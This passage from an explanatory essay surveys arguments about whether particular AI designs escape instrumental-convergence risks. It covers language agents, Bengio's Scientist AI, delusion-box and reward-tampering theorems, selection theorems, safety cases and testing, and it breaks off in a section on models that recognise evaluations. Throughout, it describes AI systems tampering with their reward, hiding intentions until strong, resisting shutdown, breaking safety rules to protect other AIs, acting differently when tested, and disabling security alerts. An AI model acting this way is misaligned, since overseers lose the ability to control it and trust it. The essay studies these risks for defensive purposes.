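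Loosemore's main objection is that such an AI would contradict itself. It would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short, so it ought to take its programmers seriously if they told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error. The scenario works only if the AI replies "I don't care", an attitude Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Loosemore thinks any coherent superintelligence would notice the contradiction, give up the doctrine, and rebuild itself as a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence.

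This argument works for an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest is evidence that it misunderstood them. If its goal is to raise dopamine levels, the protest is evidence of what the programmers want, but not of what raises dopamine. The AI can admit that it often makes mistakes and still conclude, correctly, that the drip will raise dopamine levels.

Loosemore also makes a prediction as general as any of Omohundro's, that even the worst-designed Canonical Logical AI will never become a monster, although by Loosemore's own count there are no examples of such an AI. Omohundro predicted almost the reverse, that a self-improving system would find the inconsistencies in its preferences and turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser. Both expect an AI to inspect itself, find a flaw and rebuild itself in the architecture that each considers more rational. How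 a real system would change, if it changed at all, depends on what it counts as a flaw.

### Raising an AGI

Goertzel's case for exempting his design from the general argument depends on how the system is raised as well as on its architecture. His project, OpenCog, is an open-source framework for AGI that combines probabilistic logic with a part that works more like a neural network. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explain how they would make such a system likely to treat people well.

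Under the proposal, the system has a few stable "top goals", from which it works out subgoals. Pursuing these goals accounts for a large share of its activity, and the rest is spontaneous. The spontaneous behaviour would be checked for harm to the system's other goals. Each top goal would also be embedded in a network of related concepts, so that its meaning doesn't depend on a single number or sentence.

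People then teach the system, starting in a virtual world where human players reward it, correct it and explain their reasons. It can also watch how the players treat one another. Goertzel and Pitt want lessons to suit its stage of development, so it would learn to share before studying the abstract nature of justice. Once it can improve itself, it should do so slowly, with a built-in motivation to consult people about the changes.

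OpenCog would still have goals about the world and make plans. Goertzel and Pitt hope to make the other assumptions false by giving it goals that match what people want and many other values that restrain it. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) complains that people mistake the dangers of reward-maximising AI for dangers of AI in general. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI told to make us smile that paralyses our faces into constant grins. Goertzel thinks this example rules out certain simplistic architectures but doesn't apply to a system that absorbs complex values by living among people.

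Goertzel and Loosemore disagree about how reassuring humans are as a model for safe AGI. Loosemore blames explicit goals for the danger, but Goertzel and Pitt give OpenCog more of them for safety. They deliberately make its motivation less human because people are often unethical and tend to abuse power when nobody oversees them. They add that a human who could outwit everyone else might drop ethical behaviour altogether.

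"Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" says that no method can guarantee good behaviour and that nobody can estimate how far its nine proposals would improve the odds. A system with explicit goals may not pursue them, because other processes inside it can interfere. The test agents in use at the time had goals such as getting energy and company, and nobody had chosen those goals to make the agents friendly. At the end of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that his confidence in OpenCog was an intuition, and that he could fully argue only that it "might turn out benevolent if raised properly".

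That is an existence claim, and a defender of the general argument can accept it. Goertzel had criticised his opponents for showing that something could happen and then concluding that it probably would. He acknowledged that his own reasoning was also weaker than his intuition.

### Goals in plain English

Language agents are a newer candidate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe them in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is built around a large language model and files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. The program gives the model the relevant sentences, prompts it for a plan, carries out the plan and records what happens. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent began the day with the goal of running for local office and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes.

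These agents plan, and they have goals about their world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead deny that those goals are likely to differ from what people intended. Their example is a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its developers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and its language model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. People could also tell the agent that keys matter only for opening chests, which should prevent the mistake of the key-collecting agent described earlier. They could read the agent's plans and see whether it planned to seize power.

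Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini show how this might change Carlsmith's estimate of the risk. Assuming somebody builds AGI, Carlsmith put the probability at 0.4 that systems which avoid seeking power will be much harder to build. He then put it at 0.65 that some systems will meet inputs that make them seek power, 0.4 that they will permanently disempower humanity, and 0.95 that this will be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 10 per cent.

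Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents reduce the first and third numbers "very substantially" and the second moderately. Dividing the first and third by ten and the second by two lowers the risk to about 0.05 per cent. Halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter lowers it to 1.9 per cent. The results differ by a factor of nearly 40 because the argument doesn't determine how large the reductions should be. The calculation illustrates their view but isn't separate evidence for it.

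They also consider the worry that the language model might develop its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans. They find this unlikely for three reasons:

- Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent.
- Its weights stay fixed while the agent runs.
- A long-term plot would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

The first reason no longer holds for typical agents. Developers now train models to act as agents and tell them which tools they control. Much of this training uses rewards, so the problem of the Lego robot can return inside the model even when the user gives instructions in plain English. The weights usually do stay fixed while an agent runs.

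People can still read the plans, but a readable plan may leave out the real reason for an action. Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the question could sway the answers of two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, without being mentioned in their explanations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar questions on GPT-4 and didn't find the effect. Their result is mildly encouraging, but it concerns answers to biased questions, and a model that was hiding something would be a much harder case.

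### Predictors that want nothing

The most radical way to escape the general argument is to build a system with no goals about the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that capable agents are likely to develop dangerous instrumental goals, whatever their original goals. They propose a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts events but doesn't try to influence them. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Bengio and colleagues compare the system to an idealised scientist, who can model a murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

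A predictor can acquire something like a goal if its developers train it on the results of its own forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if a trusted AI forecasts 20 per cent, but 95 per cent if the AI forecasts 95 per cent, because customers then rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate. But if developers penalise the AI by the square of its error, the average penalty is 0.16 for the lower forecast and about 0.05 for the higher one. The training would therefore reward the AI for causing a bank run.

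*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out this kind of training. Its predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its released predictions never count towards its score. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training. Under the 2025 proposal, users can also ask what would happen in a world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. For the bank, this gives a forecast that can't make itself come true.

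The Scientist AI design also changes how the predictor learns from text. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people wrote, and may pick up their motives along with their knowledge. The Scientist AI would instead receive most sentences as reports that someone made a particular claim. If someone writes "I must survive at any cost", the predictor would treat this as a fact about the writer to be explained, and wouldn't learn to speak in the writer's voice.

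The 2026 paper specifies what this conversion of text must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It also proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, though this guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The exemption is therefore plausible, but nobody has yet built the full system.

### When a planner meets a restriction

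Defenders of the general argument can answer such proposals with Muehlhauser's point that a superhuman system will look for a way around built-in rules. On this view, a restriction that works on a weak system stops working once the system is clever enough.

Whether this is right depends on where the restriction is, in the system's own goals or outside them. Suppose a separate monitor cuts the chess robot off after one hour of computing time a day. If extra time would raise its win rate from 60 to 70 per cent, the robot has a reason to disable the monitor. But if the limit is one of the robot's own goals, like the aversion to self-modification discussed earlier, disabling the monitor gains it nothing.

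The reply therefore works best against restrictions that hinder a system in pursuing its goal. It doesn't show that OpenCog would try to escape values it really had, or that a Scientist AI would try to become an agent, since a system without goals has no reason to acquire them. Muehlhauser assumes a planner with a separate final goal, and Loosemore, Goertzel and Bengio each say their design doesn't fit that description.

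But greater competence can defeat a restriction even when no part of the system is trying to escape it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before it takes them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If an agent proposes ten harmful plans, the guardrail will probably stop them all. If a stronger agent searches through 10,000 harmful plans, the guardrail will approve about ten, and the agent may pick one of them because it scores best on the agent's goal, without any intention to deceive the guardrail.

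Greater competence affects the other designs differently. A language agent with a better model will understand instructions better, but its plans may become too long or too technical for people to judge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest keeping a model like GPT-4 for the reasoning and improving the agent's memory and tools, but developers keep putting stronger models into their agents. In the online discussion of their essay, a reader asked about attacks on the underlying model and noted that an earlier proposal with a similar structure had needed burdensome defences against them.

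### Exemptions under self-modification

Self-modification is the hardest test for OpenCog. In his review, Goertzel tends to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AGI that freely modifies itself will probably stop pursuing its original goals. He partly agrees that its eventual goals will have little in common with human values. He disagrees mainly about whether this would lead to human extinction.

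Goertzel even has a general argument for such goal drift. In a contest between powerful AGIs, one that can create any successor has more options than one that will only create a successor with its own goals and identity, so he expects systems less attached to either to win. This argument counters Omohundro's claim that AIs will protect their goals, but it is also a problem for Goertzel's plan. If systems that give up their goals do better, they may also give up what their teachers taught them.

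Goertzel answers that the descendants of a well-taught AGI still won't be random minds, because they start from that AGI and keep interacting with people. That is reasonable if the changes are slow. Goertzel and Pitt hope that a community of AGIs could correct any member that went wrong, but admit that this wouldn't protect against one that suddenly became much more intelligent while its ethics changed. Goertzel also accepts that nobody can rule out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while weak and attacks once strong. He sees no reason to think this especially likely and suggests looking for it in experiments with weaker systems.

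The language agent would still be exempt from the general argument after some kinds of self-modification. An agent that can edit its own files could rewrite the sentence that states its goal, but people could see the change. If developers let it retrain its model on its own experience, they would lose the protection of fixed weights, and new goals might not appear in any file.

A Scientist AI takes no actions, so it wouldn't modify itself. But Bengio and colleagues want researchers to use it to help build smarter systems. The next system is exempt from the general argument only if its developers follow the same training rules.

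### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a passive predictor into a system with a goal. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and carries out the one with the highest probability. If the goal is to win a chess match, the predictor may accurately estimate a 60 per cent chance of winning by studying openings and a 95 per cent chance by sabotaging the opponent's computer. The program then chooses sabotage. The predictor has no goal of its own, but the combined system chooses whatever action is most likely to win, like Omohundro's chess robot.

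Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent. They propose that any such agent should consist of code that people can inspect, with the predictor as a guardrail. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. If doing nothing carries a 1 per cent risk and the action raises it to 5 per cent, the odds of harm rise about fivefold, and the guardrail blocks the action if that increase exceeds its limit. In the chess example, it should block the sabotage.

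The combined system is safe only if its operators keep the guardrail, set a sensible limit and define harm well enough. The 2025 paper warns that some operators may deliberately release self-preserving agents for profit, out of malice or because they want AI to replace humanity. No architecture can stop people from building a different one. A non-agentic system could still make the world safer, for example by checking other people's agents, but the general argument would still apply to those agents.

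The same applies to narrower tools. Responsible Intelligent Systems argued that a chess program can't pursue its goal outside the game, but it accepts that a program whose possible actions extend beyond the game would find the tactics Omohundro described. As an example, it says we shouldn't be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants kills its opponent after we teach it chess.

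Language agents are already agents, so for them this test concerns who gives them their goals, because even an agent that faithfully follows instructions can be given terrible ones. Yum, a critic of Kirk-Giannini, argued that making AI systems easier to align would probably reduce safety overall, because malicious people could then use them to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replied that the original claim was only about people losing control of an AGI.

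### Both sides and today's neural networks

Loosemore was right that the first widely capable AI systems would not be Canonical Logical AIs. Language models store information across billions of weights, few of which mean anything individually, and nobody writes a utility function into them. They are much closer to what Loosemore calls swarms, though they don't fit the description exactly, because they compute each word in a fixed number of steps instead of adjusting until their units settle. They also take context into account, as Loosemore expected, so a current model doesn't interpret a request for happiness as a request for a dopamine drip.

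Language models have no explicit utility function, but they have still shown some of the behaviour that worried Omohundro. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people, acted differently when they detected a test, and resisted being shut down before they had finished a task. So neural networks can do some of the things that Loosemore considered peculiar to logical machines.

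Loosemore's prediction of self-repair remains untested, because current models generally can't redesign themselves. There is some reason to doubt it, though, because recognising a flaw doesn't always lead to correcting it. Language models often flatter their users, and a model can usually explain why flattery is a fault and still keep flattering them.

The evidence doesn't fully fit Omohundro's account either. He would predict that an AI would resist shutdown in the middle of a task. But *AI Safety* also describes "peer preservation", in which AIs break safety rules to protect other AIs. This puts the rule-breaker at risk and doesn't seem to help with the task its user gave it. The paper suggests that models may have learned this behaviour by imitating human drives in their training text.

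If that explanation is right, a human-like mind is a source of danger as well as a possible protection, and an architecture that learns from people without imitating them has an advantage. Experiments could help distinguish the two explanations. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should stop resisting when another system will finish the task for it, while one that has picked up a human attachment to survival may resist anyway.

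## What can be proved about a class of designs?

Loosemore, Goertzel and Bengio each recommend a class of designs, which is narrower than all possible minds but broader than one machine. Most claims about such classes are informal, but theorists have proved a few. A class-level result is a proof or argument about all designs that share a stated feature, such as learning from a reward signal. It can establish more than an argument about every mind because it assumes more.

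| Class | What we assume | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| any program | only that it is a program | no single checker can tell, for every program, whether it will do harm |
| utility maximisers | the system picks the action with the highest expected utility | very little, until we add what the utility function measures and how the system judges changes to itself |
| reward-trained agents | the system learns from a reward signal and plans to get more reward | a reason to take control of the signal, given further assumptions about its abilities |
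| networks trained in a given way | a particular training algorithm, with its data and rewards | how the finished network will treat some situations, such as a person overriding its actions |
| one trained model | these weights, these tools and this setting | whatever tests or proofs establish about this model |

A theorem about a class of designs applies to every design in it, but a finding about one design doesn't establish anything about the others. The classes in the table also aren't neatly nested. For example, a network trained with rewards need not be a reward maximiser.

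### Four agents and a device for fooling themselves

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compare four ideal utility maximisers with unlimited computing power. All four learn how their environment works from experience. They differ mainly in what they value:

- The reward-seeking agent values the reward it receives.
- The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal once, the sooner the better.
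- The prediction-seeking agent values predicting its next observation correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out as many theories about its environment as it can.

Each agent may come across a "delusion box", a device that replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent programs it to show. The box stands for any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

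Suppose the reward-seeking agent thinks the box exists with probability p, and that it can earn an average reward of r without it, where the largest possible reward is 1. If it relies on the box, it can expect at least p, because a working box always shows a reward of 1. If it doesn't, it can expect at most r when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't, which averages pr + (1 − p). It therefore relies on the box at the latest when

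p > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

The threshold is two-thirds if honest work earns a reward of 0.5, and 91 per cent if it earns 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but enough evidence that the box works will always cause it unless honest work already earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent can start to prefer the box much sooner. Suppose its goal is to see a checkmate through its camera, and each step of delay halves the value of seeing one. If a real win takes ten steps, it is worth 1/1,024. If the agent can program the box to show a convincing checkmate in three steps, that is worth 1/8 if the box exists. The agent therefore prefers the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing.

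The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, because it can show itself the same image forever and predict it perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box, because it chooses what the box shows and so would learn nothing about the world by looking.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' code. In one simple case, the only possible change turns the reward-seeking agent into a program that always sets its own reward to 0. With the box, the original agent gets full reward at every step as long as its code stays intact. The best reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This supports Omohundro's claim about self-protection, but for a specific class of agents in a specific situation. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", because not all have rigorous proofs.

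Bengio and colleagues extend this reasoning to an agent that can't yet tamper with its reward. If it expects to gain that ability, it already has a reason to survive until then and to hide its intentions.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for an AGI. Their result shows only that such an agent won't fool itself, which is a small part of being safe. An agent that cares only about learning might run harmful experiments on people, and it would still protect itself so it could keep learning.

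A designer can also repair the goal-seeking agent. The agent fails because its goal refers to its observations, so a fake checkmate counts as a real one. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining the utility function over the agent's model of its environment instead. A robot that values winning positions in its model of the actual chessboard gains nothing by covering its camera with a picture of a winning position. This works only if the model is accurate, but an inaccurate model also causes simpler problems. In the paper's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

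### When does an agent protect its goals?

Omohundro expected nearly all powerful systems to protect their goals, and Southan and colleagues replied that rationality doesn't require it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates its own future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum value of 1.

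Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step while it cares about chess and would earn only 0.05 if it stopped caring. With a discount rate of 0.9, a constant amount per step adds up to ten times that amount. Three kinds of agent then value the change differently:

| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | by whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
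| ignorant | by its present function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| realistic | by its present function, taking into account how the change would alter its behaviour | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent reliably protects its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent is safe, in the sense that each later version of the agent keeps choosing well by the original utility function. Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy is safe, so an agent might still have followed an optimal policy that wasn't.

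The proof doesn't cover every way to cheat. A realistic agent won't replace its utility function, but it may still hack the chess program so that the program reports wins. The proof also doesn't show that the agent is safe if its original goal was wrong, because a realistic agent resists people who try to correct that goal. If its designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it has a reason to switch the learning off.

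In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter turn the idea into a rule for designers called current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function). Under this rule, an agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. They argue that with a clear rule like this, people don't have to guess which agents are safe from this kind of tampering. That is true of a hand-written planner, because anyone can read in its code which function it uses, but a trained network has no line of code that specifies this.

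For trained agents, the training method can play a similar role. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a summary of work by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, considers agents whose actions a person may override. How these agents respond depends on the training objective, and some standard methods produce agents that ignore the possibility of an override. Such an agent doesn't count being stopped as a loss, so it has no reason to prevent it. Whether a feature is safe can depend on which danger the theorem is about. Ignoring overrides makes an agent easier to control, but in the chess example, a similar ignorance of its own future made an agent careless with its code.

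### Six assumptions about reward

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. People point a camera at the display and have a computer pass the number to an agent as its reward, hoping the agent will learn to improve the world.

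But the agent's experience fits two hypotheses: its reward may depend on the number on the display or on the number the camera records. The agent can find out which is true by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward rises to 1, because the computer bases the reward on the camera's image. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep the card there and stop anyone from taking it away.

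Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, turn this story into an argument about advanced agents that plan far ahead in an unfamiliar environment and learn their goal from what they observe. It has six assumptions, roughly as follows:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
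3. It has no strong initial bias towards the goal that people intended.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. With enough kinds of action available, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. It can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Designers can't do much about the first and last assumptions without making the agent less capable, but they have more control over the others. A risk-averse agent may avoid untried actions such as covering the camera, which makes assumption 2 false, but it may also avoid useful actions that nobody has tried. Operators can discourage the test by shutting down any agent that touches the camera, although a clever agent may find a test they don't notice. They can also limit the agent's actions, for example by keeping it off the internet.

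Designers would find it harder to make Assumption 3 false on purpose. They would need to describe the intended goal well enough to build in a preference for it, but people often use rewards because they can't describe what they want. Training on human text might supply some of that preference, though how much would depend on how the training was done.

The remaining option is to build an agent that doesn't plan far ahead to get reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss four approaches and have concerns about all of them. Myopic agents care only about the near future, while other agents imitate people. Quantilisers pick at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system works out people's goals from their behaviour.

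*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* develops the myopic approach in a design called BoMAI. The agent works with a human operator in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent maximizes only the reward it gets before then. It could influence the outside world only after the door opens, which is too late to increase that reward, so it gains nothing by seizing power there. Under its assumptions, the paper proves that the agent will eventually learn this.

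In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how often the six assumptions would fail in practice. He thought assumptions 2, 3 and 4, which are among those designers can influence, were the most likely to fail. But he gave only a 10 per cent chance that, if careless developers build dangerously advanced agents, every such agent will break at least one of the six. After adding the chances that laws, a powerful group or universal caution would prevent the danger, he put humanity's chance of survival at 61 per cent at most. He described these guesses as deliberately optimistic.

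This estimate is for the whole world, so a builder can't use it to judge how dangerous their own design is. If a builder makes one of the argument's assumptions false, the argument no longer applies to their design, but it still applies to the world unless every builder of such an agent does so.

Critics also dispute whether trained agents pursue reward at all, as Turner did when he criticised his own theorems. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to use its early tries to learn what raises the score and then do more of that, which amounts to deliberately pursuing reward. He thinks the agent would try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too.

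The argument is convincing about the games but less convincing about the agent's other behavior. A person can work out that a drug would feel wonderful and still decide not to take it. Many language models also receive no reward signal while they work for users, so they can't experiment on one. The camera example therefore doesn't apply to them, unless training has already taught them to care about whatever grades their work.

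### What competence requires

All the results so far start from what an agent values or how it learns. Theorists can also start from how well an agent performs and work out what its internal structure must be. Wentworth (2021) proposed a research programme to do this in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem shows which kinds of agent a process such as evolution, training or market competition will favour across a broad range of environments.

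The Kelly criterion, a rule about betting, is a simple example. Suppose gamblers can make the same bet again and again at even odds, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each time. In the long run, the richest will almost certainly be those who stake about a fifth of their money each time. Those who stake everything each time soon go broke. This holds for any gambler, human or machine, whether or not they know any mathematics, but we can't use it to predict what the winners will do with the money.

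*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

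On every goal of up to n steps, the agent must perform at least this well:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see what such an agent chooses can work out each transition probability P, with an error of at most

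√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an action works half the time and δ is 0.2. The error is then at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.011 if it can handle goals of 5,001.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot gets up a slippery ramp on 70 per cent of its attempts. We tell it to try the ramp 100 times, but first let it choose whether success will mean getting up at most 60 times or more than 60. A competent robot chooses "more than 60". If we ask again with 80 in place of 60, it chooses "at most 80". Its choice switches near 70, so we can infer that its chance of getting up the ramp on each attempt is about 70 per cent.

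We can do this without looking inside the robot, so the theorem holds for any architecture and any kind of training. It also doesn't require the agent to meet the conditions of the expected-utility theorem. Richens and colleagues add that we can fit a utility function even to random behaviour, whereas their theorem shows that the agent has learned something true about its environment.

The term "world model" can suggest more than the theorem shows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, including video generators and simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a model. The theorem shows that the information is in the agent's choices, but not that the agent has a separate part that stores the model or that it uses the model to plan.

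An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely each result is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind. An agent has to learn them only when its tasks are long.

An agent can also do well at long tasks without knowing what causes what. It may know that two gauges on a machine always move together, but not which one drives the other. It would need to know this if somebody disconnected one of them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that can cope with enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

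These results support the premise Omohundro needed, that a capable agent can foresee the consequences of its actions, but not his conclusion about what it will want. The agent in the theorem takes its goal as an input and has to be good at all goals up to a certain length, so whether it protects an off switch or disables it depends on the goal it is given. Knowing that the agent has a model of the world doesn't help us predict which goal it will have.

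We also can't simply combine this theorem with Turner and colleagues' shutdown theorem. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, whereas Turner and colleagues assume that it can never leave the off state. No environment meets both conditions, so we would have to extend at least one of the results to use both.

### Average performance and limited information

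Few real agents do well on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The formula's guarantee does not cover such agents, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a small average error if the agents did well on average at long goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves results that require only good average performance. These results also cover agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to such agents too.

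Nayebi's agents bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. Regret is the gap between an agent's success rate and the best possible rate, divided by the best possible rate. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the agent bets on it nine times in ten and against it otherwise. It wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of its bets. Always betting on the event would win 80 per cent, the best possible rate, so the agent's regret is 7.5 per cent. We can also use regret to calculate how often an agent bets the wrong way. If its regret on bets like this one is only 1.5 per cent, it must be betting the wrong way just 2 per cent of the time.

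Nayebi derives a theorem about memory from this. For example, a robot has to bet on whether a closed door will open when pushed. The chance is 10 per cent if the robot locked the door earlier and 90 per cent if it didn't, but the door looks the same either way. A robot that keeps no trace of what it did has to bet the same way in both cases. If the cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, when it could win 90 per cent by remembering. Its regret is about 44 per cent, so any robot with much lower regret must remember whether it locked the door.

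Winning bets doesn't always reveal how likely an agent thinks an event is. The agent may make the same bet whether it thinks the chance is 60 per cent or 90 per cent. To tell these cases apart, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeats the choice with lotteries that have different chances.

What an agent must know also depends on the tests. If the door is almost always unlocked, a robot that always bets that it will open will have low regret without needing a memory. Good results on a set of tests therefore don't show whether an agent can make distinctions that the tests don't require.

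One of Nayebi's results might help researchers apply findings about one design to another. If two agents do well on the same tests and neither remembers more than it needs to, their memories must encode the same distinctions, though the labels may differ. But large networks store much more than any given set of tests requires, so they will rarely meet the second condition.

### Which conditions can a builder check?

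Builders can use a class-level result only if they can tell whether their design meets its conditions. They can check some conditions from the set-up, such as whether the agent receives rewards while it works, which tools it can use, and what its reward function is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, studies agents that maximise an imperfect substitute for what their designer wants, where the reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. A builder who rewards an agent for following an approved procedure can see that this condition doesn't hold.

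Performance is harder to check, because to calculate regret, builders need to know the best possible success rate. They can work this out in a small simulation but seldom in the real world. Comparing an agent with the best other agent they can find isn't enough, because both may be far from the best possible. Nayebi's version has a practical advantage here, because average performance on a fixed set of tests is easier to estimate than performance on every goal.

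Conditions about what an agent values are the hardest to check in a trained network. Even if its rewards depend only on the current episode, the agent may have learned a goal that extends beyond it, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

Proofs also differ in how well their conclusions hold when a design almost meets their conditions. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, a slightly higher failure rate makes the recovered model only slightly less accurate. A proof that relies on myopia can fail much more suddenly. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per episode by honest work, but could give up all of this episode's reward to seize control of its reward signal and then earn 1 in each of the next million episodes. A perfectly myopic agent gains nothing from this. But if the agent gives each later episode a thousandth of the weight of the present one,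 the extra 0.1 per episode is worth 100 to it in total, and it loses only 0.9, so it would seize control.

The same problem arises when builders move from an ideal algorithm to a practical one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* defends starting with the ideal, on the grounds that nobody can prove anything about "future AI" until someone replaces that vague idea with a definite algorithm. BoMAI needs far too much computation to run. The paper expresses the hope that builders will one day give practical systems the features that made BoMAI safe, but only if a proper analysis justifies doing so. Builders would have to show that the room is sealed and that the trained network is indifferent to anything that happens after the door opens.

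## What can the analysis of a single design establish?

A builder can use a proof about sealed rooms and myopic agents only after someone shows that the particular room is sealed and the particular network is myopic. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases as one way to do so.

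The evidence for a safety case comes mostly from testing the system, inspecting its internals and proving things about its program.

### Testing, and the situations nobody tested

A test shows what a system did in one situation, and many tests give an estimate of how often it fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little optimistic, since a million miles without an intervention gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three per million miles.

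The estimate also covers only conditions like those in the test. If other drivers get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old record may no longer apply. Attackers create a similar problem by looking for situations that testers missed. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it can't put a model in every possible environment. It runs fixed sets of tasks based on known failures, watches models at work, and gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. Watching real work revealed a failure that few people would have thought to test for. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. But rare failures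 may take a long time to appear in real work, and some would be too serious to wait for.

### When a model recognises the test

More testing doesn't help much if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

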